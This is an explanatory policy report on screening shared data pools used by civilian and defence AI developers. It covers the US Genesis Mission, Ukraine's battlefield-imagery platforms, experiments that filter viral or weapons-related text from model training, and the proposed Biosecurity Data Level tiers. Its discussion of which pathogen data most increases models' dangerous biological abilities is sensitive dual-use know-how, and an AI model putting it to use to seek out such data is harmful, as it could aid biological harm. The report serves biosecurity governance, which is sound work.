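# Screening Shared Data Pools Used by Civilian and Defence AI Developers

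## What shared civilian and defence data pools are

A data pool is a collection of datasets that many organisations can use, under common rules, to train or test artificial intelligence (AI). The data may be scientific, such as protein structures, reactor measurements and patient records, or military, such as drone footage of tanks and infantry. A mixed pool serves both civilian and defence developers. For example, a university group looking for cancer drugs and a weapons laboratory testing a new alloy may log in through the same portal and search the same catalogue.

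Governments build these pools because publicly funded research has left valuable data scattered across agencies and laboratories, often in incompatible formats, and a model trained on all of it may find patterns that no single laboratory could. The breadth of the data also creates risk. Some datasets could help a model acquire a capability of concern, meaning something it can do that would materially help cause large-scale harm. Others are harmless separately but become sensitive when combined, which specialists call the aggregation effect or mosaic effect. Screening therefore covers which data may enter the pool, who may use it and for what purpose, and which results may leave.

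The term dual-use has two senses. In export control it describes something with both civilian and military uses, such as a thermal camera or a machine tool. In the life sciences it describes work that could bring both benefit and serious harm, whoever carries it out. For example, knowledge of how a virus evades immunity helps vaccine designers and could also help someone planning an outbreak. Images of cargo ships have obvious military uses but would not help anyone start an epidemic, so a screener who looks only for dangerous biology will miss them. A screener who asks only whether a user is civilian or military will miss certain pathogen data that would be hazardous even in a pool with no military users.

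### The path of a dataset

A dataset passes through five steps on its way from owner to finished model.

1. **Deposit.** An owner, such as a laboratory, a hospital, a company or an army unit, offers a dataset and describes what it contains, where it came from and which legal limits apply to it.
2. **Sorting.** Someone assigns the dataset to a risk class or a security zone. For pathogen data, one proposal is a five-tier scale of Biosecurity Data Levels, which ranks data by the dangerous abilities it could give a model.
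3. **Request.** A developer asks to use the data, and the pool's managers check the person, the employer and the project.
4. **Training.** The developer trains or tests a model, either on a copy of the data or inside a secure computing system that the pool controls.
5. **Release.** Results leave the pool. They include papers and statistics and, above all, model weights: the numbers a model learns in training, which carry what it took from the data.

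If the depositor describes a dataset badly, the sorter puts it in the wrong class, and the people who review a request a year later have only the wrong label to go on. Existing institutions cover parts of this process. Export-control law can apply when data or a model reaches a foreign recipient, and committees inside research institutions have long reviewed risky biology projects in advance. Neither was designed for model training, which may turn thousands of datasets into a single file of numbers.

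### Screening data compared with restricting a model

Developers can also control a model after they have finished it by training it to refuse dangerous requests, filtering what users ask and what the model returns, closing the accounts of people who misuse it, or keeping the weights on their own servers. These controls govern what the model will do for a particular person, whereas screening data happens earlier and affects what the model has the chance to learn.

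The difference matters most once other people have the weights. Anyone with a copy can try to retrain the model to drop its refusals, but to restore missing knowledge they must first find data that would teach it. Bennet (2026), in *DOE Seeks Input for Genesis Mission Initiative to Build Open-Weight AI Models*, reported that the US Department of Energy (DOE) was consulting researchers and companies on a programme of open-weight models, meaning models whose weights others can download and run themselves. The programme falls under the same initiative that pools the department's scientific data. After releasing such a model, the department can no longer close an account or add a filter, though its earlier choice of training data still has an effect.

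Screening data is also less precise than controlling access to a finished model. A model's operator can answer a vaccine company and refuse an anonymous user, but removing a dataset from training affects every user of that model, including the vaccine company. This is the main argument for sorting data into tiers with different conditions instead of simply excluding it. Screeners must decide before anyone knows which models developers will build, and every developer in the pool inherits the decision, whether or not it was right. Screening one pool doesn't remove copies elsewhere, so a developer can add a dataset back if it is in a public archive.

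### Three kinds of pool

Pools differ in how many of the five steps they have. An open scientific repository has a deposit step and perhaps some sorting. The Protein Data Bank, a public archive of the three-dimensional structures of proteins and other large molecules, lets anyone download its contents, so a defence contractor can train on them without making a request that someone could review. Such repositories have no later check to catch hazardous data, so any screening has to happen in the first two steps. Some facilities for open research therefore have strict content rules. In 2024, the rules at NERSC, a DOE supercomputing centre for publishable science, barred classified or controlled military information, export-controlled code and data, and personal and health information.

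A government platform built for both civilian and defence developers has all five steps, at least on paper. Its operator knows who the users are, can attach conditions to their projects, and can in principle inspect what they take away. The Genesis Mission in the United States is one such platform. The European Union and China both have policies that could produce an equivalent. The EU is setting up common data spaces for health and other sectors, and Chinese policy has for years promoted "military-civil fusion", the sharing of technology between civilian and military bodies. These policies do not show whether a pool serving both kinds of developer already exists in either place.

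Military data collections opened to contractors and friendly states also have users to check and results to inspect, but they belong to a defence ministry or an armed force and serve a military purpose from the start. Civilian uses come later, as a by-product. The leading examples are Ukrainian.

### The Genesis Mission

President Donald Trump launched the Genesis Mission on 24 November 2025 as a national programme to apply AI to science. The White House's *Executive Order 14363* (2025) made the Secretary of Energy responsible for it. The Department of Energy runs 17 national laboratories and contains the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which is responsible for the country's nuclear weapons. The programme's infrastructure, the American Science and Security Platform, is meant to combine supercomputers, cloud computing, automated laboratories, AI agents (programs that carry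 out long tasks with little supervision) and foundation models (large models that others adapt to particular jobs). These would all draw on federal, proprietary and open scientific data.

Section 3 of the order requires the Secretary to provide "secure access to appropriate datasets", subject to classification, privacy and intellectual-property rules, and to run the platform to federal cybersecurity and supply-chain standards. Within 120 days, by late March 2026, the Secretary also had to identify a first set of data and models, record where they came from, and draw up a plan for adding more from other agencies, universities and approved companies.

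Section 5 requires the Secretary to write standard agreements on data use and model sharing for collaborators outside the federal government, and to set uniform rules for their access to datasets, models and computing. Those rules must require compliance with classification, privacy and export-control requirements. The Secretary must also establish procedures for "the highest standards of vetting and authorization" of users.

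These duties apply more to requests and training than to sorting. The order names only legal tests: whether the data is classified, private, proprietary or export-controlled. A pathogen dataset could be none of these and still help a model develop a capability of concern. The Secretary could exclude such a dataset under the word "appropriate", but the order does not define the word or mention what a model might learn from data. The Secretary must also report to the President each year under six headings, including the platform's status, users, scientific results and partnerships, but none of the six covers refused requests or security incidents.

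Genesis is a mixed pool because it joins civilian and weapons data. According to the Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission Data Team*, a fact sheet from April 2026, a single team is preparing experimental, simulation, production and operational data from both DOE and the NNSA. The team is also setting up "federated" governance, in which many owners keep their own data and follow common standards. *The Genesis Mission Has Launched!*, a DOE Office of Science slide deck from March 2026, lists potential sources including genomic data for biotechnology, operating records from reactors and the electricity grid, satellite imagery and government intelligence on nuclear proliferation, and signatures for tracing nuclear material to its origin. It also lists "eight decades of classified and unclassified records", including reports and images from nuclear tests.

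These are kept in more than one place. The NNSA runs the security-focused research challenges through a separate mechanism. FedScoop's *NNSA aims to balance modernization, asset protection amid Genesis Mission* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the agency, working with Amazon Web Services, authorised its first agency-wide cloud environment for secret and restricted data, which it will use to support Genesis. The civilian counterpart is the American Science Cloud, which links models, curated data and computing across the DOE laboratories. In GovCIO Media's *Genesis Mission Spurs New Government Industry Partnership Model*, Gina Tourassi of Oak Ridge National Laboratory described it as coordinating resources "on the open science side". Genesis therefore resembles a shared catalogue, login and rulebook for separate data stores more than a single warehouse. The hard cases for screening arise when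 something moves from one store to another.

### Zones, owners and data contracts

In *AI as a National Instrument for Science, Energy, and Security*, Grisham (2026), who co-leads the data team, writes that the programme intends to divide its data into three "security fabrics", green, yellow and red, but does not define them. *Genesis Mission Infrastructure Team*, a companion fact sheet from the Department of Energy, describes a platform that has to operate in open, restricted and classified environments, and the three fabrics probably correspond to these. The infrastructure team also plans to secure both data and models at different classification levels. Models need securing because one trained on red data would carry some of that data in its weights, and moving the model to a green system could expose red data there.

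Each laboratory or programme in this scheme keeps control of its own data, and Grisham calls these units "self-managed data domains". A domain registers with the platform and remains responsible for curating its data, deciding when to retire it, and controlling access. A data contract sets out what the domain must do to take part, and users reach the data through a common gateway. The idea dates from the programme's beginnings. In a question-and-answer session from around late 2025, American Science Cloud staff promised separate enclaves for data of different sensitivity, with providers controlling both access and movement.

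The advantage of owner control is that the people who produced a dataset usually know best what is sensitive in it. Its weakness is the aggregation effect, because a laboratory can judge its own data but cannot see what a user will combine it with. Two owners may each approve a request correctly and together release something that neither would have released alone. Grisham lists mosaic effects among the major challenges the programme still has to address, along with data-use agreements, the difference between access by humans and access by AI agents, and frameworks for assessing the risks of all of these.

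Grisham's documentation plan has three tiers: a machine-readable catalogue entry, a "data card" that introduces the dataset, and a "datasheet", written mainly by people, that covers intended use, limitations and ethical considerations. The datasheet is the natural place to record a hazard, but the plan reserves it for published, "elite" datasets, leaving other datasets without one. Grisham also proposes storing the reasoning and results of AI agents next to the data they worked on, so that later models can learn from them. Output from the fifth step would then return to the first as a new deposit, and someone would have to sort text that no human wrote and that may draw on several restricted sources.

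### Users and vetting

In March 2026, about four months after the order, experts from across the Department of Energy were still "devising" a plan for cybersecurity and user vetting, according to slides from its Office of Science that month. By then the department was already inviting applications for $293 million in research awards.

Outsiders were arguing over vetting before the plan existed. The trade publication MeriTalk reported that twelve Republican senators wrote to the Energy Secretary in January to say that vetting could not be a sufficient safeguard. They asked the department to bar Chinese nationals from the national laboratories altogether, and noted that it had approved some 3,200 for access in the 2024 fiscal year. In *The Genesis Mission has a security problem*, Lee (2026) argues that the laboratories built their supercomputers for small groups of known researchers and have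 little experience of controlling identity and privileges when one job runs across a laboratory machine, a commercial cloud and a shared data store. Lee works for ShorePoint, a security firm with a commercial interest in this diagnosis, but Grisham also lists security standards for work that spans such systems as an open problem.

The American Science Cloud's *Getting Started* guide, as it stood in September 2026, requires a team to win a Genesis award before it can seek access. The lead researcher then completes a questionnaire on the resources the project needs and waits for approval. Each member applies for an account, preferably with a recognised institution's login, and the cloud's staff approve or reject the application. Finally, the lead researcher or a deputy admits each member to the project. Computing time and model access belong to the project, within an approved scope, not to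 individuals. Only teams with Phase I awards, the smaller of the two types, could use the system at that point, according to the cloud's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

Tying access to a project is sensible because it gives reviewers a stated purpose to judge. The rest of the process is less thorough than the order's language about the highest standards suggests. The first step is a competition for research money. The guide gives no criteria for the account review, and the final decision on who joins belongs to the person who gains most from a fully staffed team. This may be adequate for a few hundred grant-holders working mostly with models and open data, but it would be a weak basis for opening the yellow zone.

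### Expansion and status in November 2026

In July 2026 the programme expanded beyond the Department of Energy (DOE). The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) set out plans for more than 15 federal agencies to contribute awards, facilities and specialised datasets, and to work through the DOE-built platform. The Department of Veterans Affairs will combine health records and the genomes of its Million Veteran Program with DOE supercomputing. NASA and DOE will apply AI to more than 150 petabytes of space data. The Department of War (the administration's name for the Department of Defense) and the NNSA will use AI to speed up the design and testing of conventional and nuclear weapon components.

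Six of the 18 challenges in the announcement involve the Department of War, and four of those concern biology or medicine: finding new uses for existing drugs, scaling up industrial biology, predicting how living systems behave, and detecting biological threats. In each of the four, the department works alongside civilian health or agriculture agencies. Biology is therefore the field where civilian and defence developers are most likely to use the same data. It is also the field where the two senses of dual-use overlap most.

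DOE demonstrated the platform the same week. FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform* (2026) reports that 278 teams from 342 institutions were due to receive access, and that any partner, from a laboratory to a private business, could use a single sign-on. The demonstration was a recorded video that emphasized speed: "Pick your model, generate a key and you are working." Easy entry is a reasonable goal for a scientific service, but it means that screening depends on checks made before the user generates a key.

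In late November, Wilkinson (2026), in *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*, reported that the Genesis Mission had around 15 participating agencies, about 70 organisations in its consortium, and $2.5 billion in computing, model access and other support from industry. Congress had not yet passed the programme's funding for 2027. The Department of Energy put the first year's cohort at 297 projects. Darío Gil, the under secretary who directs the mission, told Wilkinson that "a huge amount of effort" was still necessary to make the collected datasets ready for AI, and in early December the department still said it "is building" the platform. The delay is useful for screening because much of the data has not yet reached the stage where someone must sort it, and rules are easier to set before developers have trained on the data than after.

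### Ukraine's battlefield data

Ukraine's collections are defence pools that the government has opened to outsiders, not mixed civilian platforms. Experience with them applies only partly to Genesis because the collections have one kind of owner, one overriding purpose and the urgency of a war.

Brave1, the Ukrainian government's cluster for defence innovation, launched its Dataroom in early 2026. The Dataroom is a secure environment that runs on software from Palantir, a US data-analysis company, according to Digital State UA's *Ukraine Launches Brave1 Dataroom with Palantir to Train AI Models*. Its first datasets are visual and thermal images of aerial targets, especially the Shahed attack drones that Russia launches at Ukraine. The images span different weather, times of day and sensors, so that models train on conditions close to those an interceptor drone will meet in flight. Ukrainian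 defence developers can apply for access, which they receive after a security clearance. More than 100 companies had access by June 2026, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom*.

The ministry describes a second platform, Avengers Labs, where Ukrainian and foreign companies train models on millions of annotated frames from combat sorties. This is probably the one Ukraine opened to its allies in March 2026. Reuters' *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies' AI models* (2026) reports that Defence Minister Mykhailo Fedorov announced a platform on which partners could train models without Ukraine giving away sensitive data. The article does not name the platform, but the millions of annotated images and the foreign partners fit Avengers Labs better than the Dataroom, whose users are Ukrainian.

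Fedorov's assurance is plausible for the images, but it is less clear that it covers the models. If partners send in their code and never receive the footage, Ukraine keeps private whatever the footage reveals about its positions, units and equipment. But partners only benefit if they get a trained model, or the use of one. The model's weights encode what it learned, such as how a camouflaged vehicle looks in infrared, and by implication what Ukrainian cameras can and cannot pick out. Neither the Reuters report nor the ministry's account describes a check on models before partners receive them.

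On 24 August 2026, President Volodymyr Zelenskyy and Prime Minister Andy Burnham signed an AI partnership in Kyiv. The UK government's *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning* describes the UK as the first international partner to gain access to the Avengers database. The Ukrainian ministry had already mentioned foreign companies on the platform, so "first" presumably refers to governments. The data comes from thousands of daylight cameras and infrared sensors, which have recorded millions of objects, from artillery and air-defence systems to infantry. In return, Ukraine gets help from British universities, researchers and technology companies.

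The agreement puts defence and national security first, but the British government also mentions civilian uses such as air traffic control and train systems. Three start-ups, Sintela, Mind Foundry and Skyral, are taking part in pilot projects. One project combines Ukrainian data with British technology to turn buried fibre-optic cable into a long AI-enabled sensor. The sensor will first guard a UK defence site against "protestors and hostile actors", and the government suggests it could later be used at airports, prisons, railways and energy plants. Battlefield data may therefore help to monitor civilians in a country at peace. The announcement sets no conditions on such reuse, and approving a company when it requests access would not add any, because the new use appears only once the technology works.

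## How training data gives a model a dangerous ability

Withholding a dataset from a pool is worthwhile only if it changes what a model can do. It may not, because the model could learn the same thing from another source or be unable to learn it even with the dataset. Developers can test this by training the same model with and without the dataset and comparing the results.

### Measuring a dataset's contribution

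Let S be a model's score on a test of some ability, D the dataset in question and P the rest of the pool. The contribution of D is the score with it minus the score without it:

contribution of D = S(P + D) − S(P)

For example, if a model answers 60% of a set of virology questions correctly after training on the whole pool, and 45% after training on the pool without D, then D contributes 15 percentage points. The two models must otherwise match in design, size and the amount of computing used. They should also train on the same amount of data, or the second might do worse because it had less of it. Running the same comparison on a test of something useful, such as general biology, shows how much useful ability is lost by leaving D out. The best data to exclude adds a lot to a dangerous ability and little to useful ones.

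D contributes less when similar data is public elsewhere. Suppose D is a collection of viral genomes and an open archive already holds most of them, or close relatives of them. A developer who trains on both the archive and the pool loses almost nothing if the pool excludes D. P should therefore include everything a developer could realistically train on, not just what the pool holds. By this measure, some alarming datasets contribute very little, and excluding them mainly inconveniences honest users. Unpublished measurements from a government laboratory can contribute more because a developer can't get them anywhere else.

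D's contribution can also rise when D is combined with other data, which is the aggregation effect. In an invented example, one dataset lists the genetic sequences of many virus variants, and another records how each variant behaved in the laboratory but identifies it only by a code. A model scores 40 with neither dataset, 42 with either one alone and 60 with both. The laboratory records therefore contribute 2 points to a pool without the sequences and 18 points to a pool with them. An owner who tests the records alone will find only the 2-point contribution.

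Testing every combination of datasets is impractical because each would need its own training run, and ten datasets can be combined in 1,024 ways, counting the empty set. Researchers have instead removed one broad category of data at a time, such as all viral proteins, and screeners have to extrapolate from the results.

### Protein and genome models trained without viruses

A protein is a chain of amino acids that biologists write as a string of letters. A protein language model learns by predicting letters that its trainers have hidden. Once it has learned which letters fit where, it can estimate whether a mutation will damage a protein. Researchers can check those estimates against laboratory measurements.

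The developers of one such model, ESM3, filtered the training data for the openly released version, which has 1.4 billion parameters. They removed about 10.6 million sequences: viral proteins, proteins from organisms on a US government list of dangerous agents and toxins, and close matches to either. They also trained an unfiltered version with the same amount of computing, so comparing the two shows the effect of filtering. In the results below, the mutation scores measure how well the model's ranking of mutations agrees with the laboratory ranking, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. The structure score runs from 0 to 1.

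| Test | With the data | Without it | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effects of mutations in viral proteins | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| Structure of viral proteins | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.04 |
| Effects of mutations in other proteins | 0.46 | 0.45 | 0.01 |

The filtered model predicted viral mutations about as well as a fixed table of how readily one amino acid replaces another in nature, which contains no information about any particular virus. Filtering reduced its ability to predict structure much less, presumably because viral proteins fold according to the same physics as all others. But even the unfiltered model predicted viral mutations less well than an older statistical method, so the filter removed a modest ability that other software already offered.

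Evo 2 is a larger model that works on DNA. In *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, Brixi, Durrant and colleagues describe versions with 7 billion and 40 billion parameters, the larger trained on 9.3 trillion DNA letters. They excluded the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the organisms whose cells have nuclei, including humans, other animals and plants. The trained model predicted the sequences of these viruses poorly. For proteins from viruses that infect humans, its estimates showed no correlation with measured fitness (how well each variant functions). This result fits with the ESM3 experiment but is weaker evidence, because there was no version of Evo 2 trained with the excluded genomes for comparison.

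In *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) rely on both exclusions to argue for controls on pathogen data, including the proposed Biosecurity Data Levels. They also call for systematic tests of what happens when developers include or exclude particular datasets. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, Oxford and elsewhere, have since run the most thorough such test, reported in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. They trained models of the ESM-2 design from scratch at five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. They used four filters. The widest removed all viral proteins and their close relatives, and the narrowest removed only proteins from viruses that infect humans.

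Removing viral proteins from the training data made models of every size worse at predicting hidden letters in viral sequences, but barely changed their performance on other proteins. The loss was greater in larger models. On the mutation test, it was 0.068 at 650 million parameters and 0.124 at 3 billion, with no statistically significant loss in smaller models. From the smallest size to the largest, scores on viral mutations rose by 0.196 for the unfiltered models but by only 0.071 for those trained without viral proteins. On mutations in other proteins, both groups improved by about 0.23. A screener who tested a dataset on a small, cheap model could therefore conclude that it was harmless, even though a larger model would gain a good deal from it.

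At 650 million parameters, the widest filter removed 4.8% of the training entries and the narrowest removed 0.11%, but the narrowest still did more than 60% as much damage to the model's predictions of viral sequences. This supports targeted exclusion, since most of the effect came from a small part of the data. The advantage may shrink with scale, because broad filtering added more in larger models. Maiwald and colleagues did not train a 3-billion-parameter model with the narrow filter, so they could not test this at that size.

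Even "viral proteins" was too coarse a category. In the largest model, retroviruses accounted for most of the lost ability, and they were the only family for which the researchers could be confident of a loss on the mutation test. The loss for the family that includes influenza was only 0.018. The unfiltered model had been best at retroviruses, so it had the most to lose there. A near-zero contribution from a family's data may therefore only mean that today's model can't yet use that data, and the result could change with a better model.

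These findings rest on a single training run for each model, and they measure knowledge of viral proteins, not the ability to cause harm. Maiwald and colleagues point out that nobody has a benchmark for estimating that ability from such knowledge for this kind of model. Further training on the withheld kind of data restored at least part of the missing ability in both Evo 2 and the ESM-2 models, so excluding data from training protects best where the data is hard to get.

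### Filtering the text that language models read

General-purpose language models learn biology from papers, textbooks and websites. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such a model would stay ignorant of dangerous biology if its training text barely covered it. The researchers trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, or word fragments, of mostly web text. Their first filter flagged every document containing at least two terms from a list based on papers about sensitive biology. In the main training phase, they removed all the flagged documents, which made up 8.4% of the total. In a shorter final phase, a strict version of the filtering again removed everything flagged (9.4% of documents), while a lighter version passed the flagged documents to a small classifier and removed about 5%.

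To measure the effect, O'Brien and colleagues used WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions on knowledge related to biological weapons but fairly harmless in itself. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on this test, compared with 25% for random guessing, so they dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also built a second test that scored each answer separately, without showing the model the alternatives. The filtered models did no better than chance on this second test. They did worse than the unfiltered model on the cleaned-up multiple-choice test but kept some ability, which may partly reflect skill at guessing.

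The filtered models showed no measurable loss in common-sense reasoning, reading comprehension or general knowledge outside biology, and filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training. However, the strict filter discarded about one document in twelve, and O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that removing so much could affect a model in ways their tests would miss. The same filter would probably remove far more from a scientific pool, where a larger share of the documents would contain the listed terms.

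The effect of filtering was also fairly durable. Filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on related text, or some 300 million tokens, more than ten times what models protected by other methods could withstand. But they could still use sensitive information when the researchers gave it to them. This matters for a platform like Genesis, where AI agents will search the data as well as train on it. Keeping a dataset out of training does little if an agent can still open it through the catalogue.

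Anthropic ran a similar experiment on a wider range of weapons. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, used a classifier to find and remove text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, then trained pairs of models on filtered and unfiltered data. They kept the number of training examples equal within each pair. On harmful questions from the WMDP benchmark, accuracy fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, where guessing would give 25%. They describe this as a 33% reduction, which comes from comparing how far each model was above chance:

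(30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) = 5.8 / 8.7 ≈ 0.67

The filtered model kept about two-thirds of the measured ability. The removed text contributed only 2.9 percentage points, because the unfiltered model had little of this ability to begin with. At the chosen setting, the filtered model showed no significant drop on tests of general knowledge, science, mathematics, prose and code. Chen and colleagues give a single figure for all four types of weapon, so the experiment provides little evidence about nuclear data. Such data is likely to matter more in a pool that includes the records of a nuclear weapons agency.

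The researchers also compared several classifiers on sample documents written by a language model, and a large model following written instructions was the most accurate. But when they used it as a second check on real training data, the resulting model scored slightly higher on the harmful questions than one trained on unfiltered data. They suspect that the real documents differed too much from the samples. A screening tool can therefore label test documents almost perfectly and still fail to change what a model learns.

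Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and tried to remove models' knowledge of it while preserving their knowledge of biology. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and compared removing whole documents with removing only the relevant words and phrases. Both methods became more effective as the models grew. After document filtering, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about a thirtieth of the computation. After the finer filtering, it did only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth. The filtered models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions, with no noticeable loss in other subjects.

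The difference arises because models can learn from fragments of text. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early language model, learned some basic French from phrases quoted in its training documents, although its developers had meant to train it on English. Similarly, a pool that excludes a sensitive dataset may still contain papers that quote it, tables that summarise it, or notes by an AI agent that once analysed it. Screening whole datasets is the coarsest approach, and its effect may be closer to the thirtieth than to the seven-thousandth.

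This kind of filtering works better on knowledge than on behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues note that removing toxic text has not reliably made models safer, perhaps because rudeness requires no rare facts, whereas technical knowledge comes from a small number of documents. People who screen shared pools are mostly concerned with technical knowledge, so this limitation should matter less to them than to a chatbot developer.

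AI companies also filter training data, but they disclose little about it. Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) quotes OpenAI's statement that it filtered the training data of its open-weight model, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge". Stella Biderman, one of the researchers behind *Deep Ignorance*, told the magazine that public research is rare because it is expensive, and that for competitive and copyright reasons, companies avoid revealing their methods. So the published evidence comes mostly from models far smaller than those that most worry governments. The trend with size is encouraging, but extending it to the largest models is a guess.

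### What models can learn from ordinary data

The case for screening narrow categories assumes that a model needs data about a dangerous property to learn it. Bloomfield and colleagues state this assumption openly. They expect measurements of what viruses do to matter more than sequences alone, because living systems are so complex that the outcome can seldom be predicted from the sequence. They also concede that several models already predict viral fitness from sequences without such measurements, and write that their framework would need revision if this became the norm.

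Evo 2 shows why this is a serious possibility. Nobody labelled the genes in its training data, yet it learned where genes start and stop and could estimate which human mutations cause disease. Harmful mutations tend to disappear during evolution, so the sequences that survive carry information about what works. Generating new biology is harder than scoring mutations, but researchers have made progress on that too. Pannu's (2025) testimony to the US Congress, *Examining Biosecurity at the Intersection of AI and Biology*, described researchers who had used AI to write complete genomes for bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria, and then made working viruses from them in the laboratory.

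In the exclusion experiments, training on some viruses did little to help models with others. Evo 2 trained on many bacteriophage genomes, but this did not enable it to judge proteins from human viruses. When Maiwald and colleagues removed only some viral families, performance fell mostly on those families, so the models had not made up for the missing data by learning from the other viruses. Training a filtered model on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins did improve its predictions for viral proteins, but it still did worse than an unfiltered model given the same training.

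Models seem to infer function from sequence fairly easily when they have been trained on data from related organisms, but to generalise much less easily from one group of organisms to a distant one. If so, screeners who restrict only laboratory measurements of certain viruses, and allow every sequence from those viruses, may be restricting too little. Restricting all biological data would be excessive, because most of it seems to contribute little to abilities involving dangerous viruses.

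A more practical reason to expect screening to matter is that good biological data is scarce. *Importance of Data in AI-Enabled Biological Models* (2026) summarises a chapter of *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences*, a 2025 report by the US National Academies, which advise the government on science. According to the summary, the Academies found few high-quality, well-organised datasets outside areas such as protein sequences and structures. AlphaFold, the model that predicts protein structures, depended on about 200,000 structures that laboratories had worked out over decades and deposited in the Protein Data Bank. No comparable dataset exists for viruses. Public databases hold millions of viral sequences, but only a few come with detailed measurements of infectivity, disease or immune evasion.

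The report judged that models at the time could not reliably predict how transmissible a virus would be or design a new pathogen, and the summary attributes this largely to missing data. New datasets that link sequences to properties such as transmissibility would therefore be an early sign of new abilities. Pannu, who co-wrote the Biosecurity Data Level proposal, told Congress that a shortage of high-quality data was limiting biological models, but that automated laboratories could produce more of it. The report's judgement about what models can do will go out of date sooner than the point about data.

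A dataset contributes more to a model's abilities when there is less public material to replace it. But relieving such scarcity is also the purpose of a programme like Genesis. A messy archive that no one can train on contributes almost nothing to any ability, but it could contribute a great deal once a data team has labelled it consistently and linked it to measurements held elsewhere. Screeners therefore need to review a dataset again after curation, even if they approved the raw version.

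The National Academies recommended treating biological databases as strategic assets, recording carefully where data comes from, and watching for datasets that signal worrying abilities. They did not conclude that governments should restrict biological data broadly. Their position fits the experimental evidence fairly well, because the measured effects are real but concentrated in particular kinds of data.

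### Imagery and target detection

All of these experiments used text, proteins or DNA, so they don't show how much labelled satellite, thermal or battlefield imagery improves target detection. A defence ministry could measure this using the same method. It would train one detector on public images and another on the same images plus its own labelled frames, then test both on footage that neither had seen. The contribution of the ministry's frames would be the difference in the share of targets found, at an equal rate of false alarms.

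Ukraine's Dataroom contains drone images taken in deliberately varied conditions, which suggests testing how much variety matters. If it matters as much as that design implies, a thousand more frames of a drone in clear daylight should add less than a hundred frames in fog. The number of images, which governments often announce in the "millions", would then be a poor guide to what a collection contributes.

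How easily a developer can replace missing images probably depends on the kind of image. Commercial satellites photograph ships and airfields all the time, so an overhead image of a cargo port is easy to replace. Few civilian archives are likely to contain infrared footage of camouflaged vehicles under fire, and a developer without access to a war would struggle to recreate it. A civilian collection of thermal video, made for finding lost hikers, might contribute little to targeting until someone adds a small set of labelled military vehicles. Imagery also goes out of date in a way that a viral genome does not, because an army can repaint its vehicles or change its drones. A detector's score on last year's footage may therefore be a poor guide to how well it works on this year's.

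When data contributes heavily to a dangerous ability in biology, screeners have a reason to keep it from most developers. In a defence pool, however, the ministry wants models to detect targets. If images contribute heavily to that ability, it has a reason to share them with its own contractors and withhold them from everyone else.

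## Sorting data by risk when it enters the pool

A pool's operators cannot train a pair of models for every deposit, so whoever sorts the data needs a rule based on a description of it. For pathogen data, the most developed rule is the Biosecurity Data Level (BDL) scale. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, *Science*, February 2026) proposed the scale, and the companion workshop paper by Bloomfield and colleagues defines its tiers.

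The proposal has less formal backing than some coverage suggests. More than 100 researchers endorsed an earlier appeal to keep AI from being used for harms such as bioweapons, but Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* reported that they had endorsed the framework itself. The appeal followed a conference for the 50th anniversary of the 1975 Asilomar meeting on genetic engineering. It called for a system to control access to data, and the tiers were proposed later.

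### The five tiers

| Tier | What a model could learn from the data |
|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Anything not covered below |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in the genomes and proteins of viruses that infect eukaryotes |
| BDL-2 | How viruses from families that could cause pandemics in animals spread to new hosts, survive in the environment or escape detection |
| BDL-3 | What makes viruses from families likely to infect humans transmissible, virulent, or resistant to immunity and medical treatment |
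| BDL-4 | What makes some variants of potential pandemic viruses more transmissible, more virulent or better at evading immunity than known natural strains |

Controls tighten with each tier, from a registered account at BDL-1 to approved uses inside a secure computing system at the top tier. The names resemble those of laboratory biosafety levels, but the scales are separate, so work in a high-containment laboratory doesn't automatically produce high-tier data.

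Older biosecurity rules often rely on lists of dangerous pathogens. A list is easy to apply, but it can restrict harmless data about a listed pathogen, such as a map of past outbreaks, and it misses undiscovered viruses. BDLs avoid both problems by ranking data according to the abilities it could give a model. But someone has to predict those abilities, a difficulty that Rozenshtein, Pannu and Bloomfield (2026) discussed in *Scaling Laws* as one of the challenges for the proposal.

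The current wording makes the prediction harder because each restricted tier covers data "reasonably anticipated" to teach a model certain things. Yet Bloomfield and colleagues criticise earlier US policy on dual-use research for giving scientists the same vague test, and say data rules should leave little room for local judgement. They recognise that the tiers are not yet precise enough and want experts to specify the viral families, types of data and quantities that belong in each. Until then, two careful screeners could put the same dataset in different tiers.

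Most biological data stays at BDL-0 because the proposal keeps data open by default and restricts only what might contribute to a pandemic. Crop genetics, cancer scans and most human protein data would remain open. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Bioinfohazards*, Pannu called 99% "a pretty good guess" for the share at BDL-0, and guessed that the top two tiers would affect a few dozen laboratories or fewer. No one has counted, and she said that work in private laboratories was particularly hard to see. The share also depends on whether it is measured in bytes or datasets. A table of measurements from a virology laboratory may take up less space than a single medical scan, so 99% of the bytes could be harmless even if more than 1% of the datasets needed attention.

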